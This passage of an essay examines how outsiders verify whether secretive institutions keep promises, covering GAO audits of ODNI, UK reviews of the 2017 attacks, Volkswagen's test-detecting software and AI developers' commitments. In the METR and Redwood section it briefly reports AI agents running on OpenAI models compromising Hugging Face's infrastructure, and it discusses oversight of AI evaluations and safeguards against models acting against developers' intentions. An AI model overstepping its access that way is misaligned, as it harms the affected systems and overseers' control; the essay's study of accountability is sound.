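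### The director of national intelligence

A longer series of figures comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. A 2022 law requires the GAO to list each year the recommendations that the director of national intelligence has not fully carried out. The director's office (ODNI) then has 120 days to report what it has done or plans to do about each one.

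GAO's 2026 list, *Director of National Intelligence*, shows 76 of 139 recommendations (55%) as implemented. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from GAO's letters (GAO 2024, 2025). *The Intelligence Director's Office Hasn't Said Yes or No* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the letters, gives the number of open recommendations on which ODNI had no recorded position in 2023 and 2026. The first two figures for 2023 are derived from changes that GAO reported a year later.

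| September | Made since July 2011 | Implemented | Open | Open, with no recorded ODNI position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 30 | 63 | 27 |
| 2024 | 108 | 63 | 39 | 24 |
| 2025 | 122 | 72 | 44 | 37 |
| 2026 | 139 | 76 | 57 | 50 |

In the first year, the share of GAO's recommendations that ODNI had implemented rose from 7% (for those made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022) to 56% (for those made in 2019 to 2023). The new law is an obvious explanation, since ODNI now had to account for every open recommendation to the congressional intelligence committees.

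But GAO closes a recommendation only when it has documentation, so some of the 33 closures that year may have been for older work that ODNI had only then documented. Some of the 39 recommendations still open may likewise be finished. In May 2024 ODNI told GAO what it had done or planned to do about every recommendation then open, but for these 39 it had not sent documents showing that the work was complete, and GAO wrote that it therefore could not assess whether to close them. Even an overseer with access to classified material sometimes cannot tell whether work is unfinished or just undocumented.

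ODNI then slowed down, implementing nine more recommendations in the following year and four in the year after that, while new ones arrived faster. It never replied to the 2024 letter. According to GAO, ODNI officials blamed internal delays, partly due to changes in leadership and organisation, and said they would cover the missing year in their reply to the next letter.

ODNI also trails the rest of the government in carrying out GAO's recommendations. Bureaucracy Times reports that federal agencies implemented 77% of the recommendations from fiscal years 2020 to 2025, while ODNI implemented 47%. Secrecy may not explain the gap, because ODNI differs from other agencies in other ways too. It has to coordinate an 18-member intelligence community, and many of its open recommendations concern matters such as security clearances and accessible doors, which are difficult for bureaucratic reasons.

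The public can read only some of the open recommendations. GAO's public list for 2025 gives the wording of 13 of the 44, and the other 31 are in separate enclosures for sensitive and classified items. Other published figures give even less detail. IC OIG (2026), the highlights of the semiannual report from the intelligence community's inspector general, lists 30 new recommendations, 23 closed and 84 open. An outsider can tell from these totals that the backlog is growing, but not whether the open recommendations concern clerical errors or illegal searches.

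### What a missing answer means

By 2026 ODNI had no recorded position on 88% of the open recommendations. Bureaucracy Times suggests an innocent explanation, that ODNI was most likely to finish the recommendations it had agreed with, leaving mostly those it never answered. This fits the earlier years but cannot explain the last one, when the number of open recommendations that ODNI had agreed with stayed at seven and the number with no position rose by 13. ODNI must have had no recorded position on at least 13 of the 17 new recommendations.

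An agency can have a clear opinion even when GAO records no position, because GAO counts only formal written comments on draft reports. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* notes that ODNI did not explicitly agree or disagree with four recommendations, including one on checking the reliability of agencies' data, but "raised concerns". In another case, GAO made three recommendations to improve access for disabled employees in secure facilities, and the public record lists "no comment" from ODNI. According to Bureaucracy Times, ODNI had agreed to the same recommendations in a sensitive companion report in March 2024, yet all three were still open in September 2026.

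An agency's recorded position on a recommendation is also a poor predictor of whether the agency will act on it. In 2014 ODNI agreed to two recommendations about how agencies revoke security clearances, and both were still open 11 years later. In 2024 the open list also included two recommendations about how quickly agencies process clearances, both of which ODNI had rejected. A year later they were off the list, and GAO must have counted them as implemented, because the number closed for other reasons had not changed. Four cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat an institution's public agreement or refusal as evidence of what it will do.

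Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which has wide access to classified records, publishes redacted versions of its reviews, often with the government's response to each recommendation. That is more than the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually provides. Someone still has to check later whether the recommendations were carried out, as Anderson did in Britain with 104 of them.

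A list of unfinished work can also shrink when little of the work has been done. GAO marks certain recommendations to ODNI as priorities for the director's personal attention. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the number of these fell from 14 to six in about a year. ODNI implemented one, while GAO removed the priority label from eight others and added one new recommendation.

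### When the overseer has lost track

An institution may say nothing about its follow-up because it has no information about it. This is close to Dye's original case, in which a manager has no news to disclose. GAO found an example at the Pentagon when Congress asked it to examine the office that checks whether the Department of Defense's intelligence units obey the law and departmental policy.

According to GAO's *DOD Intelligence* (2024), the office carried out 25 inspections from 2017 to 2022 and made 329 recommendations. Some concerned training or efficiency, while others concerned rule violations, such as military units producing intelligence without the authority to do so. Staff followed up manually and largely chose which recommendations to pursue and what to enter in the office's database. When GAO searched the database for two inspections of the National Guard Bureau, it found neither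 their findings nor their recommendations.

The office could not tell GAO how far the inspected units had acted on recommendations it made before a 2022 change in procedure. Its head said it had lacked the resources to monitor them. If a member of the public had asked how many of the 329 recommendations the units had carried out, and the office had refused to answer on grounds of secrecy, that person could not have told that the office did not know.

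GAO recommended better monitoring, and in 2025 the office introduced a new tool for tracking its current findings and recommendations. GAO reviewed the documentation and closed the item as implemented. GAO did not mention in its published explanation whether the office went back over the old recommendations, so that question remains open even if the "closed" status is accurate.

The office had also planned to replace its regular inspections with studies of high-risk topics, though it later decided to keep inspecting. Officials at two military commands told GAO that they ran training and internal checks every year because they feared failing an inspection that came only every three or four years. If these commands are typical, follow-up affects whether people keep their promises as well as whether anyone finds out. An institution that expects no check has less reason to do the work, so published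 figures from programmes with regular checks may overstate how often promises are kept in programmes without them.

### Scoring AI commitments from outside

GAO has also examined a set of promises the Department of Defense made about AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's strategy for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. The department did not need to hide anything to fall behind, since it had published an ambitious plan without hiring enough people to carry it out.

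No auditor of comparable standing keeps a public list of what AI developers have promised and done. Outside assessors do test developers' models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that they focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They give comparatively little attention to how the company manages risk, which many of its promises are about. Companies also often update their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them.

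Researchers have tried to score developers from public documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had agreed to eight commitments first announced in 2023, which included outside testing and protection of model weights. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) They turned each commitment into a detailed scoring scheme and gave credit for conduct the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

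The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights. A company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, so silence is less informative on this commitment than on any other. In the terms of the worked example, w is high, though not necessarily 100%. A company could name an outside security standard it meets, or give the date of its last independent audit, without helping a thief much. If some companies publish this information and others with similar security needs do not, there is more reason to doubt that the silent ones kept the commitment.

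A zero for failing to publish research on social risks would be much stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero for a commitment a company could carry out privately, because research can't be published in secret. A single overall score mixes these two kinds of commitment, and a company can raise its score by writing more about work it was already doing.

Later scorecards do not always measure follow-through. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They examined what each framework commits the company to do, which is useful because a vague promise is easy to keep. But the scores don't measure whether the companies follow their frameworks.

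### Company responses to outside findings

The closest AI equivalent to GAO's lists is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about advanced AI models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

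The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings they judged to meet their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no publicly documented response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

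This definition is demanding. Suppose an outside group finds a way to make a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The company blocks it within a week and mentions "improved biological safeguards" in its next system card, but doesn't credit the group. That would count as no response, although the company did what the group presumably wanted. The company may have kept the details vague on purpose, because an exact description of the fix could help someone get around it.

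The study's figure is therefore close to a minimum. Companies documented a qualifying response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they document every response they make, the true rate is also 14%. If they document half, it is 28%, and if they document a quarter, it is 56%. The true rate would be near 100% only if they documented about one response in seven, which is hard to believe because a company would often want to announce that it had fixed a publicised flaw. But public documents don't show whether the rate is nearer to 14% or 56%, and a policymaker might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

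Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses by companies, but they do not conclude that companies fail to respond. They documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the remedy, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport.

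GAO's experience with ODNI suggests that a duty to respond would help most by making the reasons for silence easier to tell apart. A company might have to choose between "fixed", "not fixed", "we dispute the finding" and "fixed, with details withheld". It could still lie, but readers would no longer have to guess which of the four its silence meant.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can make a more definite accusation when a company publishes both its rule and the fact that triggers it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its safety framework as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.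 It argued that OpenAI had also broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had followed the rule in the sense it intended.

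Much of this dispute was about the framework's text. Both sides could read it and knew the cybersecurity rating, so the Midas Project could point to a particular passage and OpenAI had to answer it. Secrecy became a problem only with the second part of OpenAI's answer. If the rule does depend on long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how well it tested for such autonomy, and outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own assessment.

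The ambiguity in the wording was avoidable, since explaining when a safeguard is required does not reveal how to defeat it. If OpenAI had published its interpretation before it had a model to release, critics could have objected to the rule itself, and nobody would have wondered whether the company chose the interpretation to suit the model.

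## Whether reviewers with full access find what matters

A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could have told the public whether the company had tested GPT-5.3-Codex properly for long-range autonomy, but this would have helped only if the reviewer was likely to recognise a poor test. In a few cases, several reviewers examined the same secret work with different degrees of access, which gives some idea of how often reviewers miss such problems.

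### What an assurance is worth

In the most secretive version of the earlier example, institutions keep 60 of every 100 promises, and an outsider who hears nothing can be only 60% confident that a given promise was kept. Suppose a cleared reviewer examines all 100 cases and announces which promises the institutions seem to have kept. The reviewer confirms 57 of the 60 kept promises (95%) but cannot vouch for the other three, perhaps because the paperwork is poor, and mistakenly confirms some of the 40 broken promises.

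| Share of broken promises wrongly confirmed | Kept promises confirmed | Broken promises confirmed | Chance that a confirmed promise was kept | Chance that an unconfirmed promise was kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| 20% | 57 | 8 | 88% | 9% |
| 60% | 57 | 24 | 70% | 16% |
| 95% | 57 | 38 | 60% | 60% |

The chance that a confirmed promise was kept is

k × a ÷ (k × a + (1 − k) × b)

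where k is the share of promises kept, as before, a is the share of kept promises that the reviewer confirms, and b is the share of broken promises that the reviewer wrongly confirms.

A reviewer who wrongly confirms 20% of broken promises raises an outsider's confidence from 60% to 88%. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 60% raises it only to 70%. In the bottom row, the reviewer confirms kept and broken promises at the same rate, so the outsider learns nothing. All four reviewers may publish the same sentence, so the public has to guess which of them wrote it.

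Wrongly confirming a broken promise does much more damage than failing to confirm a kept one. If the reviewer in the 20% row confirmed all 60 kept promises, the chance that a confirmed promise had been kept would still be only 88%. If the reviewer instead halved b to 10%, it would rise to 93%. The public should therefore prefer a rather suspicious reviewer. One who confirmed 80% of kept promises and 10% of broken ones would give assurances that were 92% reliable, though they would refuse to vouch for 12 institutions that had kept their word.

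How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 60% of broken promises, and a promise confirmed by one reviewer is 70% likely to have been kept, a second confirmation raises that likelihood to 79% when the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer relies on the same briefing as the first and makes the same mistakes, the likelihood stays at 70%.

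An overseer cannot publish its own b, because it does not know which failures it missed. Sometimes a later investigator with better access finds out, as happened in Britain after the terrorist attacks of 2017.

### The reviews after the 2017 attacks

Four attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people between March and June 2017. MI5 and the counter-terrorism police then wrote nine secret reviews, which ran to 1,150 pages. Most examined how officers had handled intelligence before the attacks, and one proposed wider operational changes. The reviews contained 126 recommendations, which officials later merged into 104.

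The Home Secretary asked Anderson for independent assurance that MI5 and the police had asked the right questions and reached sensible answers in their reviews of the London and Manchester attacks. He spent part of every week inside the two organisations' headquarters, where he attended meetings, read drafts and challenged assumptions. In *Attacks in London and Manchester*, Anderson (2017) judged that they had conducted the reviews carefully and that readers could trust the results. For national security reasons, he could publish the recommendations only in broad summary.

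He acknowledged the limits of this arrangement, calling himself "a gadfly on the hide of the beast" rather than the director of a fully independent review. He endorsed the recommendations only as far as he was qualified to, since judging some of them required operational expertise he did not claim to have. But he thought internal reviews had an advantage, because people who write their own recommendations have every incentive to carry them out. He had also influenced the drafts as they developed, which probably improved them, but it also made him less able to notice what they had missed.

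The internal review of the Manchester bombing, which killed 22 people, found that MI5 had received relevant intelligence about the bomber in early 2017 but had not appreciated its significance. The review called the decision not to reopen an investigation into him "understandable" and concluded that reopening it would probably not have stopped him. Anderson went slightly further, writing that MI5 and the police might conceivably have averted the attack "had the cards fallen differently".

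Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published a report in November 2018 that criticised MI5 more sharply, particularly for failing to monitor the bomber's travel. But the committee also relied on the internal reviews, supplemented by evidence from senior officials. All three assessments available to the public by the end of 2018 depended heavily on what MI5 and the police had found when they reviewed their own work.

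### Anderson's return in 2019

Anderson had warned that large institutions sometimes respond to a review by "going through the motions". In January 2018 the Home Secretary asked him to find out whether MI5 and the police were doing so.

They tracked the 104 recommendations in a spreadsheet. Each had an owner, either MI5, the police, the Home Office or some combination of them. The owner reported progress to an oversight board that met every six weeks, giving a short explanation and a colour: blue for complete, green for on track, amber for some obstacles and red for significant ones. The owner also forecast the colour for the next cycle. The spreadsheet kept the earlier colours, so the board could see when an item had been stuck at amber for months.

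On 24 January 2019, 63% of the recommendations were blue and 22% were green. Only two were red, and both concerned sharing data from Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism. The owners expected to finish everything by the end of the year.

These figures rely largely on what the owners reported. Anderson had no team and did not ask for one. He wrote that a comprehensive audit would have required much time, and expertise in data science and project evaluation that he did not have. He used the spreadsheet to monitor the whole list and investigated a few priority areas himself, questioning several dozen officials and police officers. One of those areas was so secret that he could not mention it in public.

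His own investigations revealed more than the colour ratings did. Although 85% of the recommendations were complete or on track, he found that the most serious deficiencies were in the police's data capabilities, where "daunting challenges" remained.

Anderson also cautioned that completing many of the recommendations would not guarantee a safer country. Terrorist attacks in Britain are too rare for anyone to measure how a new policy affects their frequency. He therefore urged MI5 and the police to keep checking whether each change was bringing the expected benefits, and to show him their evaluations.

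A completed list can disappoint for another reason, which is that the people who wrote it may have misunderstood what went wrong.

### What MI5 officers told the Manchester inquiry

A public inquiry into the Manchester attack began hearings in September 2020 under Sir John Saunders, a former High Court judge. In November 2021 he spent ten days hearing secret evidence from five MI5 witnesses, eight from the regional counter-terrorism police and a former MI5 officer who served as the inquiry's expert. The bereaved families could not attend, but their lawyers told him beforehand which topics they wanted him to explore.

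Saunders (2023) wrote in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* that Anderson "did not see or hear everything that I did". Saunders had more time than the earlier reviewers, as well as documents that were found only when the inquiry asked for further searches. Most importantly, he could question the officers who had made the decisions. Anderson's role had not allowed him to interview them, and the parliamentary committee had heard only from their superiors.

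An official known as Witness J, who had more than 30 years' experience, gave MI5's corporate account. He testified in open session that when MI5 received the two pieces of intelligence in the months before the attack, it assessed them as relating to possible innocent activity or ordinary crime. Anderson had used the same description in 2017, and in a 2022 BBC interview he said MI5 had admitted to interpreting intelligence from early 2017 as probably concerning drugs or organised crime.

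The officers who had handled the intelligence remembered it differently. The officer who first assessed both pieces had wondered whether the earlier one might matter to national security. When the later one arrived, this officer and two colleagues all recognised that the two together might point to terrorism. Saunders concluded that the corporate description was not accurate.

The officer's evidence also revealed a delay. The officer thought the later piece might be a pressing national security matter when they saw it, but did not write a report the same day. MI5 defended the timing in its closing statement. Saunders rejected the defence, partly because the two colleagues had acted promptly once they read the report. He found that because of the delay, MI5 had missed the chance to take an important investigative step, which he could not describe in public.

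If MI5 had taken that step, it might have treated the bomber's return to Britain four days before the attack as extremely serious, and officers might then have followed him to the car where he kept his explosives. Saunders found a realistic possibility that this would have prevented the attack, but could not say it probably would have. That conclusion is close to Anderson's "conceivable". Their reasons differed much more, because Saunders had found a specific failure by an MI5 officer that nobody had previously understood.

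The closed evidence also contradicted MI5's internal review, which had said that the bomber was a "de facto" subject of interest for part of 2015 and 2016, meaning that investigators treated him as a suspect without formally registering him. None of the MI5 witnesses recognised this category. His status mattered because MI5 assesses how dangerous a registered suspect remains before closing the file, and nobody made that assessment of him at the end of this period.

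Saunders thought that Witness J had done his best, and that MI5 and the police had cooperated fully with the inquiry's lawyers. He did not accuse Witness J of dishonesty, but he found that the corporate position was sometimes a "retrospective justification". A corporate witness has to explain what other people were thinking, and will tend to supply a sensible reason for whatever they did, so an honest institution can mislead a reviewer who hears only from its representative.

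Witness J was right on other points. After questioning the officers, Saunders agreed with him that pressure on resources had not caused MI5 to mishandle any key decision about the bomber. The officers' evidence therefore helped to confirm parts of the corporate account as well as to correct others.

Even with full access, this inquiry could not establish everything directly. The police held messages between the bomber and a man later convicted of terrorism offences. They believed they had passed the messages to MI5, but MI5 said it had never received them. Neither organisation had kept a record of what was passed on, so Saunders could only conclude that the police had probably failed to send them.

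The inquiry was also slow. Its final volume appeared almost six years after the attack, while MI5 and the police had finished their reviews in a few months. Saunders thought they were right to move quickly, because they had urgent weaknesses to fix. Oversight should probably combine a quick internal review with a slower outside one afterwards, and treat any assurances given in between as provisional.

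Manchester is a single, very unusual case. Few secret decisions receive a public inquiry, so nobody can use it to estimate how often reviewers miss things. It does show that three earlier assessments could share a gap without anyone who wrote them being careless.

### The closed recommendations

Saunders concluded that improvements were needed in areas the internal reviews had not covered, so MI5 and the police could have turned all 104 items in their spreadsheet blue without making those improvements. He described these areas in a closed report, asked MI5 and the police for their views, and then wrote closed recommendations that only cleared readers could see.

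He released them to those readers on 5 June 2023, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings*. In the same week he held three days of hearings, largely in public, on what organisations had done about his other recommendations. When monitoring happens in secret, the public loses the chance to hear what organisations have done.

A Home Office official had to explain why ministers had rejected a recommendation that everyone who monitors CCTV at large venues should hold a licence. Saunders asked him to take the question back to the ministers. A health official had to explain why healthcare at events was still unregulated after six years, even though the Care Quality Commission could regulate it if the government deleted 35 words from existing regulations.

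Saunders thought having to report in public had "focused minds". Nicola Brook, a solicitor for five of the bereaved families, said much of the work had happened only in the previous couple of months, and wondered how much the organisations would have done without public scrutiny. Kim Harrison, a lawyer for five other families, said in ITV News' *Some organisations ‘somewhat slow’ over Arena inquiry findings, chairman says* (2023) that they were "absolutely devastated" that there would be no further hearing.

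In March 2023 the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, told the Commons that Saunders had arranged with the Intelligence and Security Committee for separate monitoring of the closed recommendations. Her answer is on the website of Julian Lewis, who then chaired the committee. Saunders and the inquiry's leading lawyer also followed up by meeting members of the security services and police over a summer. He then wrote to the families that all but two of the inquiry's recommendations had been implemented, and that work on the remaining two would ensure that they were "met or surpassed".

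The BBC's *Arena bomb inquiry was 'ground-breaking'* reported the letter without giving its date. The meetings came after he issued the closed recommendations in June 2023, so he wrote it in the later part of that year at the earliest. MI5 and the police had acted within months if he wrote it then, but took longer if he wrote it a year later.

The BBC's report also doesn't give the total number of recommendations, so "all but two" could mean three out of five or 48 out of 50. Saunders was presumably counting only the recommendations to MI5 and the police, since ministers had openly rejected his proposal on CCTV licences, but the report doesn't make this clear.

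There are good reasons to take his assurance seriously. He wrote the recommendations, so he knew what each was meant to achieve, and he had already rejected MI5's account when the evidence contradicted it. But by then he could no longer compel evidence, because the inquiry had formally ended in June 2023. The public also does not know whether he tested the changes or relied on what officials told him in the meetings.

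Anderson monitored 104 recommendations for the security service in 2019, although Saunders later told the BBC that, as far as he knew, "no-one has monitored recommendations for the security service before". MI5 and the police had themselves written the recommendations that Anderson monitored. Saunders's work was newer in that he was an outside judge following up his own secret recommendations.

He did not consider private monitoring enough. After the June hearings he insisted in an open letter that "there has to be public accountability", as reported in the BBC's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry chairman raises progress concerns*. He suggested reporting progress to a parliamentary committee or in a published document.

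In November 2025 the government published a user guide to the *Manchester Arena Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2025), an online list of 169 recommendations. Users can see whether the government accepted each one fully or partly and whether the work is complete. The guide has no category for rejected recommendations, though ministers rejected at least one in 2023. It also does not mention the closed recommendations.

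Better fact-finding did not restore trust for some families. When the final volume appeared, relatives quoted in STV News' *Manchester Arena bombing* called the failures "unacceptable". Caroline Curry, whose son Liam was killed, said she would always believe that MI5 had played a part. Uncovering a serious failure gives people reason to believe the investigator but also to distrust the institution's next promise.

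### When MI5 gave courts false evidence

In another case, MI5 gave judges a false account. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying a neo-Nazi informant who had abused his partner. A senior MI5 officer gave evidence that the service had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether the man was an informant. But another MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that he was, while trying to persuade the reporter to drop a story about him. MI5 gave the same false account to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services.

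The BBC exposed this in February 2025, using the reporter's own records of the conversations, and MI5 apologised. An internal investigation and a review by an outside lawyer both found that nobody had deliberately misled the court. In July 2025 the High Court ruled that the investigations had serious procedural flaws and that it could not rely on their conclusions. It wanted a further, independent investigation.

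The judges could examine secret evidence from the start. They had little reason to do so on this point, because a senior officer had given them a clear statement and nothing in front of them contradicted it. Someone outside the service, who had been on the other end of the phone call, corrected the statement.

Before the secret hearings begin, a reviewer can create similar opportunities by asking outsiders what they know, as Saunders did with the families. This will not always work. A reporter can describe their dealings with an agency, but usually no one outside the agency witnesses its decision to keep an old recording.

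### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

AI developers have also begun to invite outside investigators, though on weaker terms. After AI agents running on OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI gave access to METR and to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reported in October 2026. They noticed gaps in the data and told the company, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the less complete set, and might not have known how much was missing.

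OpenAI removed non-public information from the report before publication. METR and Redwood said that the company's comments also led them to reorganise the report, make it clearer and adjust its emphasis and tone, but that the published version left out nothing else that mattered to what they concluded. They still endorsed the findings, and they spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end.

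The reviewers also worried that a report like theirs could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They disclosed, as reviewers rarely do, that this risk influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

Their reasoning is understandable, because the public might learn less overall if a harsh report on one incident meant that no outsider could investigate the next five. But readers cannot tell how much milder this made the report. A reviewer who finds a serious failure and describes it gently can mislead the public almost as much as one who never found it. For the public, the reviewer's b therefore depends on candour as well as skill.

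Saunders was in a stronger position because he could legally compel evidence and did not need MI5 to invite him back. MI5 and the police commented on what he proposed to publish, but he tested their claims about national security and made the final decision.

Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing an AI company's confidential information without its consent. In October 2026 the two sides were still negotiating what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

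### What makes a false assurance less likely

In the invented case of the 90-day limit, suppose the deletion routine never reaches the copies in analysts' own folders. If the inspector interviews only the head of data, he will probably say that the routine works, because he believes it does. The system's logs will show thousands of successful deletions but not the files it missed. An analyst could easily tell the inspector about the folders if asked.

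The inspector needs both original records and direct witnesses, because each can correct the other. Witnesses forget things or embellish them afterwards, as officials did in the Manchester case. Records cover only what someone decided to record, which is why Saunders could not trace the police messages.

The inspector also needs technical staff who know where copies of a recording might be and how to search for them. A lawyer can confirm that the service has adopted a deletion rule, but might not think to ask whether the nightly backup restores deleted recordings. Anderson's stock-take is some evidence that such staff aren't always necessary, since he found the serious weakness in police data systems without a technical team. But he had help from officials who briefed him candidly, and a reviewer cannot count on that.

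On a return visit, the inspector can ask for whatever turned out to be missing the first time, as METR and Redwood did. The inspector can also find out whether the service resumed its old practices after the first inspection, which a single visit cannot reveal, however thorough it is.

Full access helps little if someone can dismiss reviewers for using it. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the PCLOB, the board whose staff had counted the implemented surveillance recommendations. One was the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who had co-written the 2018 study of overseers in eight countries. Another was Edward Felten, a computer scientist, so the board lost technical knowledge as well as votes. Only one member remained, and the board needed three for a quorum.

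Felten and the third dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold while the government appealed.

The removals give future members a reason to consider how the president will receive a critical report. They also give agencies less reason to expect anyone to check whether they carried out the reforms they promised the board. The removals do not show that the board's earlier work was biased or timid. They may not have been a reaction to any particular finding about surveillance, since the administration also dismissed Democratic members of other independent agencies.

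Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would reduce this problem, although a reviewer who stays for many years may grow too close to the people under review. AI evaluators usually have neither. A company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time without dismissing anyone.

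## How much harm disclosure does

If institutions could publish their evidence without causing harm, nobody would need cleared reviewers, who can be misled or dismissed. Institutions that refuse to publish usually predict harm without supporting the prediction. In a few cases, outsiders can compare the prediction with what happened.

### Cheating on a test that everyone knows

US regulators test a new car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised this test. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its pollution controls fully when the readings matched a test, and it cut them back on the road.

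Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy more than a year earlier, while measuring three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes, which covered highways, cities and hilly country roads. Two of the cars also took the standard test at the Californian regulator's laboratory. The table shows their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), for which the legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

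| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly roads | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The obvious innocent explanations for their high emissions didn't fit. The researchers had checked the cars and found no faults, and the road tests began with warm engines, which emit less NOx than cold ones. Car B even met the limit while cruising at a steady speed on flat stretches of a drive of nearly 4,000 km. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements alone could not show that anyone had cheated. Showing that took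 further tests by regulators and an admission from Volkswagen.

The study was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled in a conference talk that the team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

Volkswagen's engineers could write the software because they knew the test. A secret schedule of speeds would have made their work harder but would not have stopped them, because the software could still have detected a test from the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is on rollers. The researchers could recognise the problem only because the limit was public. Without it, they could not have told which of their three sets of measurements were illegal. To prevent this kind of cheating, a regulator can keep the standard test public and add another in conditions that the manufacturer can't predict.

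Outsiders can do something similar with an AI model once it is on sale, but not before release, when many safety frameworks require the developer to test it.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve had long warned that banks would game its stress tests if they knew the models, but in October 2025 it published them. Since 2019 it had described their structure and listed the most important variables. It now added the equations and coefficients of the 21 models that together produce the results, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. The coefficients make the biggest difference because they show how much each variable matters, which lets a bank calculate its result in advance. Knowing only that unemployment affects its predicted credit card losses would help a bank very little.

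The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives four reasons for disclosing more about the models. The public would have more confidence that the tests were fair, comments from academics and banks should improve the models, banks could plan with fewer surprises, and investors could judge a bank's risks better. Hintze (2026) traces the change to a 2024 lawsuit over results that the plaintiffs called volatile and sometimes unjust. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit.

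Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, set out ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Like Tarullo, he expected banks to move into loans whose risks the models underestimate. He added that if many banks choose the same loans, an error in one model could endanger the whole system.

Barr also expected public comments to make the models more lenient over the years. Banks would object where a model was too harsh and keep quiet where it was too lenient, so the Fed would tend to correct only the errors that hurt banks. The same problem could arise wherever an institution invites comments on its tests and most of the comments come from those it tests.

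Neither side had a figure for the damage. Barr noted that the Fed's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital banks would shed as a result. He said the new credit, market and operational risk models would have projected about $115 billion in extra capital for banks in the 2024 or 2025 test. But that was the effect of changes to the models, which the Fed could have made in secret, and the Fed expected a revised revenue model to offset most of it.

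In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its stress-test models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, took this as proof that public comment was making the tests stagnate. The requirements did go out of date, but a delay while a new procedure starts is weak evidence of the procedure's later effects.

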